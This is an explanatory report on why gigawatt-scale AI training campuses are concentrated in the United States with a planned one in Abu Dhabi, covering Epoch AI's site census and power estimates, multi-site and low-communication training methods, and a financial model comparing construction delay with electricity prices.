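# Why gigawatt-scale AI training campuses cluster in the United States and the Gulf

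## What is a gigawatt AI campus, and where do they stand?

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers that train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest now need more than a gigawatt (GW) of electricity. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts (MW), roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor and enough for about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Every site known to run at that size is in the United States. The best-known plan for one elsewhere is in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and France all have larger economies than the UAE, but none of them is known to have such a site in operation. The UAE is a useful comparison because all six countries are middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the United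 States nor China.

The most detailed public census of these sites comes from Epoch AI, an American research group. Epoch counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run chips specialized for AI. Such a group is a campus. The chips on a "training campus" can also run experiments and answer users' questions, and several companies can share a site. For example, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and also serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

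### What a campus contains

Most of the computing equipment sits in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. A standard rack from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs) and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Air alone cannot carry away that much heat from an AI rack, so pumps push a liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which releases it outdoors through cooling towers, where some of the water evaporates, or through chillers with large fans. Outside the buildings, the campus has diesel generators for emergencies and a substation that links it to the grid. Some campuses also have their own gas turbines, which is called on-site or behind-the-meter generation.

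The Stargate Abilene campus in Texas has eight computing buildings. It is part of Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Oracle owns the chips at Abilene, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates about 50,000 GPUs for the first building, enough to fill roughly 700 of Nvidia's racks. The site covers 3.5 square kilometers, and the eight buildings take up about a tenth of it, according to Epoch AI's measurements from satellite images and blueprints. Substations, cooling equipment, turbines and open ground occupy the rest. Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana, still under construction, covers 11 square kilometers.

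Land is therefore a poor measure of size, and so is the number of chips, because chips differ in performance. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about a quarter more power than Abilene but about a fifth less computing capacity. Analysts compare capacity, or "compute", in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Power is a useful measure because outsiders can estimate it from outdoor equipment and because the host country has to supply it. Chips can be imported, but a gigawatt block, meaning a gigawatt of dependable power at a single site, cannot in practice be bought in from far away.

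Distance from users, by contrast, hardly limits the choice of country. Epoch calculates that a signal takes about 50 milliseconds to get from Texas to Tokyo, while a current model takes roughly ten seconds to write a thousand words. Some uses, such as self-driving cars, need faster connections, but a developer of language models can look for power almost anywhere.

### IT power and facility power

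Two different quantities go by the name of a campus's power. IT power is what the computing equipment draws. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead, usually 20 to 50 percent more. To get from one to the other, Epoch multiplies IT power by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE):

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 for other operators. Air cooling raises the ratio because it is less efficient than evaporative cooling.

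Each of Abilene's eight buildings has 103 MW of IT power, which makes 824 MW for the campus. The facility would need 989 MW if the ratio of facility power to IT power were 1.2, and 1,154 MW if it were 1.4. Epoch separately estimated 147 MW of facility power per building, after comparing six pieces of evidence that ranged from 139 to 190 MW. That comes to 1,176 MW for the campus. Abilene is thus a campus of 0.8 GW measured by IT power, or 1.0 to 1.2 GW measured by facility power. The upper end of that range is more likely because the site relies on air-cooled chillers.

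Both figures describe capacity. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of that, because chips sometimes sit idle and machines need maintenance, but grid operators still have to plan for the peak.

### The largest sites in late 2026

In late November 2026, Epoch ranked Colossus 2 first, with 1,246 MW of IT power. New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, followed with 1,037 MW, then Abilene with 824 MW, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio with 676 MW, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta with 636 MW. Only the first two exceed a gigawatt of IT power, but Abilene also exceeds a gigawatt when measured by facility power. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta still fall short by that measure, at roughly 810 and 760 MW using Epoch's default ratio of facility power to IT power for hyperscalers.

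This order is recent and could easily change. On 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* had New Carlisle in first place and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Abilene ranked third because Epoch counted all eight of its buildings as running from 1 November. Oracle had said on 10 September that it had delivered six of them, or 618 MW, but gave no date for the other two, so Epoch assumed these would take as long to finish as the earlier ones had. If the two are not yet running, Abilene falls to fifth, with less than 0.9 GW of facility power. Data Center Richness points out in *Data Centers 2026* that another tracker, the research firm SemiAnalysis, ranks New Carlisle fourth in the race to a gigawatt.

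No one disputes how fast the largest sites are growing. The leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, the first Colossus in Memphis, required 300 MW, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Twenty months later, Colossus 2 has about four times that. This fits the ten-month doubling time that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives for record power capacity since mid-2024.

The 99 sites in the census together have 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. The five largest hold 28 percent of the IT power. Texas has 15 of the sites, Ohio and Virginia seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa four each. Two of the foreign sites are in the Malaysian state of Johor, and the company DayOne runs both.

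### How Epoch counts, and what it misses

Owners seldom publish the true capacity of their sites, so Epoch relies mostly on outside evidence. Its staff learn of a site from news, company statements or other databases and then look for it in satellite images. Cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Epoch gets more detail from permits. In the United States, a developer normally needs an air-quality permit for the diesel generators, and the application often includes the number of buildings, the owner and the blueprints.

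Epoch estimates a site's IT power mainly from its cooling equipment, which has to match the load because almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. Epoch counts the cooling units and estimates the capacity of each from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. It then divides the total by an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. For seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha, each with two 5.5-meter fans, Epoch estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

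When the staff know the number of chips, they multiply it by the power each chip's server draws, which is more reliable. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses the methods to check one another. SpaceX's stock-market filing implied about 830 MW for the servers alone in June 2026, or 946 MW with the rest of the IT equipment. The visible cooling could support about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW. Those two figures are 5 to 10 percent below the estimate Epoch adopted, which is a small gap for this method.

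Most estimates are less precise. Epoch expects 80 percent of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the capacity of Prometheus, estimated at 676 MW, is probably between 480 and 950 MW. Misreading the images can cause larger errors. When Epoch's staff first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which is implausibly high for a building of that size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch's published method does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

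Coverage matters more than these errors for an international comparison. The first release of the census, in November 2025, had 13 sites, all American. By 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's deployed AI compute, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent, and most of the sites were still American. Governments differ in which permits they publish, and Chinese substations are often inside buildings, where satellite images don't show them. Analysts at the Federal Reserve (2026) who used Epoch's data on computing clusters treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds for such reasons. Epoch partly compensates by including smaller sites abroad than in the United States, where the threshold is roughly 100 MW at full size. Even so, a simple count of sites probably overstates the American lead.

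The bias should be weaker for the largest sites. A gigawatt campus is hard to hide because it has long rows of chillers and employs thousands of construction workers. The sites missing from the census are mostly small, and many of them must be American. Trade data suggest that the United States has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute. If so, a census that covers 46 percent of the world total misses more than a third of American compute, even on the extreme assumption that every site in it is American. An unnoticed gigawatt campus is very unlikely in Canada or France but harder to rule out in China. This reasoning doesn't extend to sites not yet built, because permits are the main evidence for them and Epoch has fewer permits to work with abroad.

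### National shares of AI compute

Customs records help show where AI compute is located without the need to find each building. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan, and trade data show which countries import them afterward. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that, as of 27 October 2026, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18 percent or so. The American share is rising and reached 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported from the same research in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is higher when measured by number of chips, at about 18 percent of the world total, but it relies more on less powerful chips.

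Other measures agree on the American share but differ on China's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which covered 500 machines, gave the United States about 75 percent of total performance in early 2025 and China 15 percent. In similar data from May 2025, Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, long leaders in scientific supercomputing, played only marginal roles. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts chips by owner instead of location, put China's share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025. That count leaves out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch's median estimate puts at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of the country's total. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario exercise on European AI policy, puts Europe's current share at about 5 percent.

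These shares don't show where the gigawatt campuses are, because a country could in principle hold a tenth of the world's compute entirely in sites of 50 or 100 MW.

### Operating, under construction, announced

Capacity passes through three stages, which news reports often fail to distinguish. Operating capacity has chips in place and power to run them. Capacity under construction has at least cleared land. Announced capacity may exist only in a press release, and even projects well past that stage can shrink or be delayed. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* notes that OpenAI pulled out of a planned expansion at Abilene. The developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. In November 2025, Epoch expected five American campuses to pass a gigawatt of facility power during 2026. By late November 2026, three had done so,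 based on Epoch's default ratios. Over the same year, Epoch's completion date for Fairwater Wisconsin moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

The table lists the largest sites by stage. Figures in megawatts are Epoch's estimates of IT power. For sites under construction, they are the projected final size, so a campus that is partly running appears twice.

| | Operating | Under construction | Announced |
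|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2 (1,246 MW); New Carlisle (1,037 MW); Abilene (824 MW); Prometheus (676 MW); Fairwater Atlanta (636 MW) | Fairwater Wisconsin (2,263 MW, 2028); New Carlisle (1,925 MW, 2028); Stargate New Mexico (1,750 MW, 2028); Hyperion (1,632 MW, 2028); Colossus 2 (1,531 MW, 2027) | Growth of the Stargate sites in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio, to a combined 1.5 GW |
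| Gulf | Stargate UAE: 0 MW on 18 November 2026 | Stargate UAE (200 MW projected for December 2026; 1,000 MW for January 2028) | The other 4 GW of the Abu Dhabi plan |
| China | Huawei's Horinger site, with about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2; Alibaba's Zhangbei site, with about 66,000 H100-equivalents | No reliable public figures | No reliable public figures |
| Other middle powers | No site in the census above 636 MW | No site in the census above 1,531 MW | Gigawatt plans in France and Portugal; plans above 500 MW in the United Kingdom, Germany and Norway |

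The first two cells of the last row are upper limits inferred from Epoch's two top-five lists, in which every site is American. The largest campus in any given middle power may be far smaller. The plans in the third cell come from Europe 2031. The Chinese row is sparse because the Federal Reserve's analysts had too little information on Chinese projects to include China in their chart of planned clusters.

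No site outside the United States seems about to catch up. In a mid-2026 projection, Epoch AI listed the campuses likely to hold the world record for compute up to the start of 2028. The list starts with New Carlisle and Colossus 2, followed by Goodnight in Texas, a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and then Hyperion in Louisiana.

### Is Stargate UAE running?

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, beginning with a 1 GW data center. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, led by the Emirati AI company G42. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, 200 MW of it is due in 2026.

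That date has become later and less precise. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of the Emirati state investor Mubadala, said the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Near the end of that quarter, Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) said the 200 MW was due to come online "this year". G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* also gave 2026 as the expected date.

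Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on 18 November 2026, lists the site as under construction with 0 MW in operation. It forecasts that two buildings and 200 MW will be in service by 1 December. The latest high-resolution satellite image behind this forecast dates from 16 November 2025. Epoch's staff judged from that image that the two buildings were three to six months behind a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, though progressing faster. The Ajman project was itself more than a year late and due in December 2026. For Abilene, by comparison, Epoch has five high-resolution images, the latest from July 2026, and a statement from Oracle's management about the number of buildings delivered.

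As far as outsiders could tell, the first 200 MW was not running in mid-November 2026, and a start in early December remains a projection. If it had started on schedule, it would have had less IT power than Colossus 2 had in October 2025, and about a sixth of what Colossus 2 has now. As of November 2025, Epoch had seen no clear evidence of building work beyond the first 200 MW. Reuters' sources say the remaining 4 GW will now probably go to several sites around the country because of the Iran war.

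Gigawatt campuses so far cluster only in the United States. The Gulf has a large plan and a first phase under construction. The American sites are therefore evidence of what a country needs to deliver a gigawatt to one place, while we can learn from Abu Dhabi mainly what persuades companies and governments to agree to such a campus, which may be different.

### Five candidate explanations

Grid size is the most obvious candidate, because a large power system can absorb a gigawatt of new demand more easily than a small one. Cheap natural gas is another, since it lets developers generate power on site without waiting for a grid connection. Speed of approval could matter more than either if developers will pay almost any price for electricity to get their chips running months earlier. Capital may be the real limit, because a gigawatt of IT power costs about $38 billion by Epoch's estimate and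 few companies can commit to using that much. The last candidate is state backing, where a government assembles the land, power and money itself and negotiates with Washington for the chips.

Each of these explanations has to account for countries that have the relevant advantage but lack gigawatt campuses. China is hard to explain by grid size, because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but has no known AI campus on the scale of Colossus 2.

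## Why do developers want a gigawatt in one place?

Pretraining, when a model learns from an enormous body of text, is the hardest work to divide among sites because the chips must exchange data constantly. Many more countries could compete if ten 100 MW sites could do the work of one gigawatt campus.

The largest AI training runs drew 100 to 150 MW each in mid-2025, well short of a gigawatt, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from EPRI, an American electricity research institute. One of Abilene's eight buildings could handle a run of that size. EPRI forecast that the largest runs would each draw 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030.

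### How developers split training across chips

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token, a word or part of one, and the chips calculate the gradient, which is the full set of changes to the parameters that would improve the predictions. The chips process a batch of many millions of tokens, average the results into one gradient, update the parameters and start on the next batch.

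No single chip can hold a frontier model, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, chips share each matrix multiplication and combine their results in every layer. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips handles some of the layers and passes its output to the next group. In data parallelism, each group holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of the batch, so the copies exchange gradients only once per batch. Nvidia favors data and pipeline parallelism for links between data centers, because tensor parallelism needs faster and more frequent exchanges than a long link allows.

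After every batch, each copy of the model has to receive the averaged gradient before it can continue. One slow link or machine therefore leaves all the other GPUs idle, as Mark Russinovich explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Failures have the same effect, and they are common. *Agora* (2026) cites 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's largest Llama 3 model, about one every three hours.

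Distance adds delay, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel each kilometer of glass fiber. Bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, determines how long it takes to send the gradient.

### A 10 GW run over 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* worked out what a very large distributed training run would require. The design has 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together the sites would have 10 GW of facility power, enough for about 51,000 Nvidia racks with 3.7 million GPUs. As a worst case, Epoch assumed that all of this capacity would go to pretraining.

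The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion, which takes about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites must compute each batch in 4.8 seconds. Epoch allowed synchronization to take 5 percent as long as the computation, or roughly 250 milliseconds (ms). Even if every chip sat idle during synchronization, the run would take only 105 days.

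A signal takes 24 ms to travel around the ring, a tenth of the time budget. Sending the gradient takes most of the rest. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). A link that carries 6 petabits per second takes about 190 ms to send it, so the total is roughly 220 ms.

Such a link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but would be a small part of the project's cost. Epoch estimated that the fiber would cost $290 million to buy and lay and the switches $120 million, for a total of $410 million. The data centers would cost about $90 billion to build, and the racks another $150 billion.

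Ten sites of 100 MW are an easier case. The last column of the table applies Epoch's assumptions to a training run with a tenth of the computation, on a ring of the same length. The numbers of parameters and tokens each shrink by a factor of about 3.2, and the batch size shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens.

| | Epoch's design: 10 GW, 23 sites | Same method: 1 GW, 10 sites |
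|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 trillion | 23 trillion |
| Training tokens | 2,000 trillion | 630 trillion |
| Batch size | 1.1 billion tokens | 0.6 billion tokens |
| Updates | 1.8 million | 1.0 million |
| Computing time per batch | 4.8 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Time allowed for synchronization | about 250 ms | about 430 ms |
| Fiber delay | 24 ms | 24 ms |
| Gradient | 1.15 petabits | 0.36 petabits |
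| Bandwidth per link | 6 petabits per second | 0.9 petabits per second |

The smaller run has less data to send and more time to send it, so each link needs less than a sixth of the bandwidth. By this arithmetic, ten 100 MW sites could do the same work as a gigawatt campus with a delay of at most 5 percent.

### The assumptions that carry the result

The most important assumption is the batch size. Larger batches mean fewer synchronizations, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch put that limit at 1.1 billion tokens by extrapolating from work by Bergsma and colleagues (2025). The largest batch used for DeepSeek v3, a well-documented Chinese model, was 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the 10 GW run would compute each batch in 270 ms, and 220 ms of synchronization would lengthen training by about 80 percent if the chips sat idle throughout it.

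Chips can start sending the gradient for some layers while they are still calculating it for others. Epoch assumed no such overlap, and this pessimistic assumption offsets some of the optimism about batch size.

The design also depends on dedicated fiber, because an ordinary business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second could synchronize a model of only about 560 million parameters in a second. Six petabits per second is more feasible than it sounds, though. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network with 16 to 48 petabits per second between each pair of regions, although it doesn't give the distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that American companies can also use large amounts of fiber that is already in the ground but unused.

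Finally, Epoch's sites are large, averaging about 435 MW, with the smallest just over 300 MW. Their power comes from plants that run mainly at peak times, such as one in Maryland that produces 2 percent of its potential output in a year. Epoch concedes that these particular plants probably can't provide that much capacity. A country with few underused plants would have even more trouble copying the design at this scale.

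### Multi-site training in practice

Google has trained models across sites for several generations. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said in DCD's *Training Gemini* that the company trained Gemini Ultra at multiple sites, with multiple clusters at each. Google trained a later model, Gemini 2.5, using data parallelism over several groups of 8,960 chips in different data centers. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says the chips spent 93.4 percent of the time computing, despite hardware failures several times an hour. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar measure of 97 percent for Gemini 1.0, a smaller run.

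Recovery from failures took up the remaining time in the Gemini 2.5 run. We can't learn much about the effect of distance from this run, because Epoch suspects that the chips were in two to four neighboring buildings, with 20 to 200 MW in total. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 in several data centers, but Kryś and colleagues note that the distances between them are not public.

Nvidia ran a more informative test. It trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data center in Chicago and then with half of the GPUs in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The round trip for a signal was 21 ms. The chips at each site combined their gradients first, and the sites then exchanged the combined results in pieces while computing continued. According to Nvidia, the two sites together kept more than 96 percent of the single site's throughput, so the loss was within Epoch's 5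 percent allowance. But 3,072 GPUs are only about 6 percent of the number in Abilene's first building. The test shows that 1,000 km is not too far, but it doesn't show how well the method works with hundreds of times as many chips.

Microsoft has linked its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta through a dedicated fiber network. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts them roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. Microsoft says it had to spread the work over distant locations because of the availability of land and power. Its announcements describe the network's design but don't give the throughput of any run across both campuses.

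Microsoft still builds large sites, however, including both Fairwater campuses. It also works hard to keep chips close together inside the buildings. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that the data centers have two stories so that cables can be shorter. So far, Microsoft has used its long-distance network to connect very large campuses rather than to replace them with small ones.

Other hyperscalers follow a similar pattern. In *What's next in Google AI infrastructure*, Vahdat and Lohmeyer (2026) say that Google can connect 134,000 of its newest training chips in one data center and more than a million across several sites, but they don't report a training run of that size. Meta plans to spread AI work over regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. Yet Converge Digest reports that Meta once emptied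 five adjacent working data centers to get enough power and cooling for a single cluster of 129,000 GPUs. It dug new fiber trenches between the buildings and had robots built to move the racks.

China, which has an obvious interest in the same approach, launched a test network in December 2025 that links computing centers in 40 cities. The project's director, Liu Yunjie, said the network reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single center, according to Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025). The article mentions no large model trained over the network, so this figure is weaker evidence than Nvidia's.

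### Training with less communication

All the arithmetic so far assumes that sites synchronize after every batch. A method from Google called DiLoCo relaxes this. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many batches, often hundreds, and only then compares notes with the others. The sites exchange the total change in their parameters since the last synchronization, and the method treats the average as if it were a gradient:

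shared update direction = average over all sites of (parameters at last synchronization − parameters now)

Synchronizing sites once every 500 batches, instead of after every batch, cuts the average bandwidth they need to about a five-hundredth. But the copies of the model diverge between synchronizations, which can make the final model worse.

Google's newest version also lets sites run at different speeds. A central program collects updates from whichever sites are ready, so a failure at one site doesn't stop the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about what existing connections between data centers can supply. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. Average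 benchmark accuracy was almost the same, at 64.1 and 64.4 percent.

Other results are less favorable. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from earlier DiLoCo experiments that going from one site to eight was equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), a small model trained across three supercomputers had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 34.7 after 20,000 steps, compared with 28.2 for training in one place. The paper calls the value of cross-site training "operational rather than competitive".

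The newer Google experiments used better algorithms and far more computing power, so they deserve more weight than these. But *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) compares quality with ordinary training only for models of up to 9 billion parameters, and frontier models are hundreds of times larger. A developer about to spend billions of dollars on a training run has good reason to prefer a method with a longer track record.

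### Reinforcement learning and serving users

Pretraining is a shrinking part of training. It is usually followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the chips adjust the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the GPU time goes to generating the attempts, and each attempt can run on its own copy of the model without communicating with the others.

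Epoch explains that developers often let the copies lag two to five updates behind, which leaves time to send out new parameters while the chips keep working. The startup Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2 with the help of more than 800 machines around the internet. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

Updating still benefits from tightly connected chips, but it can happen far from the rest of the work. *TensorHub* (2026) describes a system that updates the model in one data center and runs the attempts in another. When every GPU in the second data center fetched the new parameters directly, each waited 7.8 seconds. When the first two GPUs fetched them and passed them on locally, only those two waited, for 2.5 seconds.

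Serving users requires even less coordination. Each answer comes from one copy of the model, and a single Nvidia rack in the Fairwater design has more than 14 terabytes of memory, enough for several trillion parameters at one byte each. A company can therefore place copies wherever it has power. Meta similarly copied the whole software stack for its social networks to each data center long ago (Meta, 2025).

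These uses make up a large share of demand. EPRI wrote in 2025 that OpenAI and Google had recently reported using similar amounts of power for training and serving. Epoch expects much of the compute in a real 10 GW cluster would go to reinforcement learning and generating training data. Most of this work could run at sites of 100 MW or less.

### The case for and against a single site

Even if a single site is not strictly necessary, developers may prefer it partly for administrative reasons. A single campus needs one set of local approvals, one main agreement with a utility and one construction workforce. Ten campuses may face ten permitting authorities. The fiber between them also needs permits, and Epoch expects permitting to be complicated when the fiber crosses state lines. Meta's *10X Backbone* (2025) calls building long-haul fiber to new data centers "painful", especially over hundreds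 of miles.

The reliability argument for a single site is more mixed. Multiple sites need long links, which can break, and engineers have to schedule work and save progress across all the sites. But a tightly synchronized cluster is also fragile. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each of which fails about once a year. With ordinary data parallelism, the cluster spent 58 percent of its time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised that to 88 percent. A developer could run all eight groups on one campus, so this result supports software that synchronizes chips less tightly, and only incidentally supports separate sites.

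The best technical argument for a single site is that it can run any training method that works across distant sites, but the reverse isn't true. A campus lasts much longer than a training method, and a new method might need far more communication than today's. A developer with one large cluster could adopt it at once. Current trends toward reinforcement learning and generated data point toward less need for communication, so the single site serves as insurance, and its value is hard to estimate.

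Several considerations favor more than one site:

- Spare power is scattered. Norris and colleagues (2025), whom Epoch cites, found that the American grid could take 76 GW of new data centers if they reduced their demand for the equivalent of about 22 hours a year.
- Utilities worry that an AI company will go bankrupt or leave after they have built lines for it. They can find new customers for 200 MW more easily than for 2 GW.
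- Transmission lines and grid stability limit how much power one place can take.
- A network of sites can keep growing after the first campus has run out of land or power.
- Separate sites are harder to destroy in a war, which may be relevant to the UAE's reported plan to disperse its remaining 4 GW.

Epoch expects companies to secure as much power as they can at each site and link sites only when they have to. It expects clusters above 10 GW to be made up of sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Microsoft's behavior fits this forecast well.

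### How far is the need technical?

Chips that share the same matrix multiplications have to be in the same rack or building, which draws far less than a gigawatt. In Nvidia's test, each site had 1,536 GPUs, which draw a few megawatts at most. At scales between a few megawatts and a gigawatt, splitting a cluster probably adds a few percent to training time and less than 1 percent to construction cost, if the sites have dedicated fiber. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this with hundreds of thousands of chips, so the true penalty could be higher.

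The remaining advantage of a single site is convenience, which can matter a great deal. Splitting a cluster across ten sites means more negotiations, and the slowest one can delay the whole cluster. A developer who can get a gigawatt in Texas has little reason to combine ten smaller sites in Britain or Japan.

Oceans are a more serious barrier. If Epoch's 10 GW run included a European site, sending one gradient across the Atlantic would take almost six seconds even with the entire capacity of the transatlantic MAREA cable, longer than the 4.8 seconds it takes to compute a batch. With ordinary methods, a 100 MW site in France could not usefully join a pretraining run of that size in Ohio. It could generate attempts for reinforcement learning or serve users, and methods like DiLoCo may eventually let it do more.

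To host frontier pretraining, a middle power would therefore need its own cluster of sites, linked by land or short sea cables. No single site would need a full gigawatt, but the country would still have to find the same total power, approve every site and attract a developer willing to use them all. The lack of one suitable site can explain why a country has no gigawatt campus, but not why it has no gigawatt cluster.

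## How much does speed matter compared with the price of power?

A developer choosing between countries may have to weigh an earlier start in one against cheaper electricity in another. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares the two in dollars, using a financial model built by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It estimates what the same 100 MW AI data center would be worth in ten countries: the United States, the UAE, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, Germany, Finland, South Korea, Australia and India. It concludes that time to power, the time from project approval to the first running chips, matters more than any cost or tax it tested.

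### How the model values a data center

In the model, a hyperscaler owns the hypothetical data center, pays for it from its own cash flow and fills it with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The inputs are the opening date, the expected revenue, and the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes. The model is run twice for each country, once with on-site gas turbines providing power until the grid connection is ready and once with the owner waiting for the grid. The published results are averages of the two runs.

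The model assumes that customers pay $10 per chip-hour at first and that the chips are busy 70 percent of the time. At that price and usage, the site earns nearly $200 million a month once it is full. Prices fall as better chips appear, and the owner replaces the chips every four years.

The result is a life-cycle value, the sum of all future cash flows after a discount for the wait:

life-cycle value = sum over all years of (cash flow in year t ÷ 1.06^t) + discounted terminal value

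The 6 percent rate is an estimate of a large technology company's cost of capital after inflation. The terminal value, which covers everything after the first twelve years of operation, is set at eight times average annual operating earnings. The total for the United States is roughly $10 billion.

### What a year costs

A late opening postpones revenue, and money already spent on land and buildings earns nothing in the meantime. A company that develops its own models also starts training the next one later and may lose customers to a faster rival. The figures below don't include lost customers, so any such loss would come on top of them.

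| Change to a 100 MW data center in the United States | Loss of life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
| Turbine cost doubles (on-site case only) | $168 million |
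| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |
| Natural gas price doubles (on-site case only) | $20 million |

A year's delay costs about 5.5 percent of the total value. That is far less than the $2.4 billion or so that a full site would earn in a year at the starting price, because the model postpones the income instead of cancelling it. The owner buys the chips later and still gets twelve years of operation. Moving $10 billion back by a year costs nearly the same amount:

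$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) = $566 million

The cost of delay therefore depends almost entirely on the data center's value and the discount rate. The table slightly overstates the cost of the shorter delays because the model discounts by whole years, so it counts the benefit of postponing the chip purchase only when a delay pushes that purchase into the next year.

Doubling the price of electricity costs a developer about as much as a delay of nine or ten months. An American developer could pay almost 17 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of the assumed 7.5 and still break even by opening a year earlier.

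In the model, the site runs gas turbines only until it connects to the grid, so the figure for natural gas reflects a limited period of use. A campus that planned to run on gas for decades would be much more sensitive to its price.

### Why electricity prices weigh so little

A 100 MW site running at full power all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours. At 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $66 million, less than 3 percent of the starting revenue. The share rises as the chips age and earn less, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect it to stay below 10 percent in most American AI data centers. They cite an estimate by the investment firm New Street Research that computing equipment loses about seven times as much value each year as the electricity costs.

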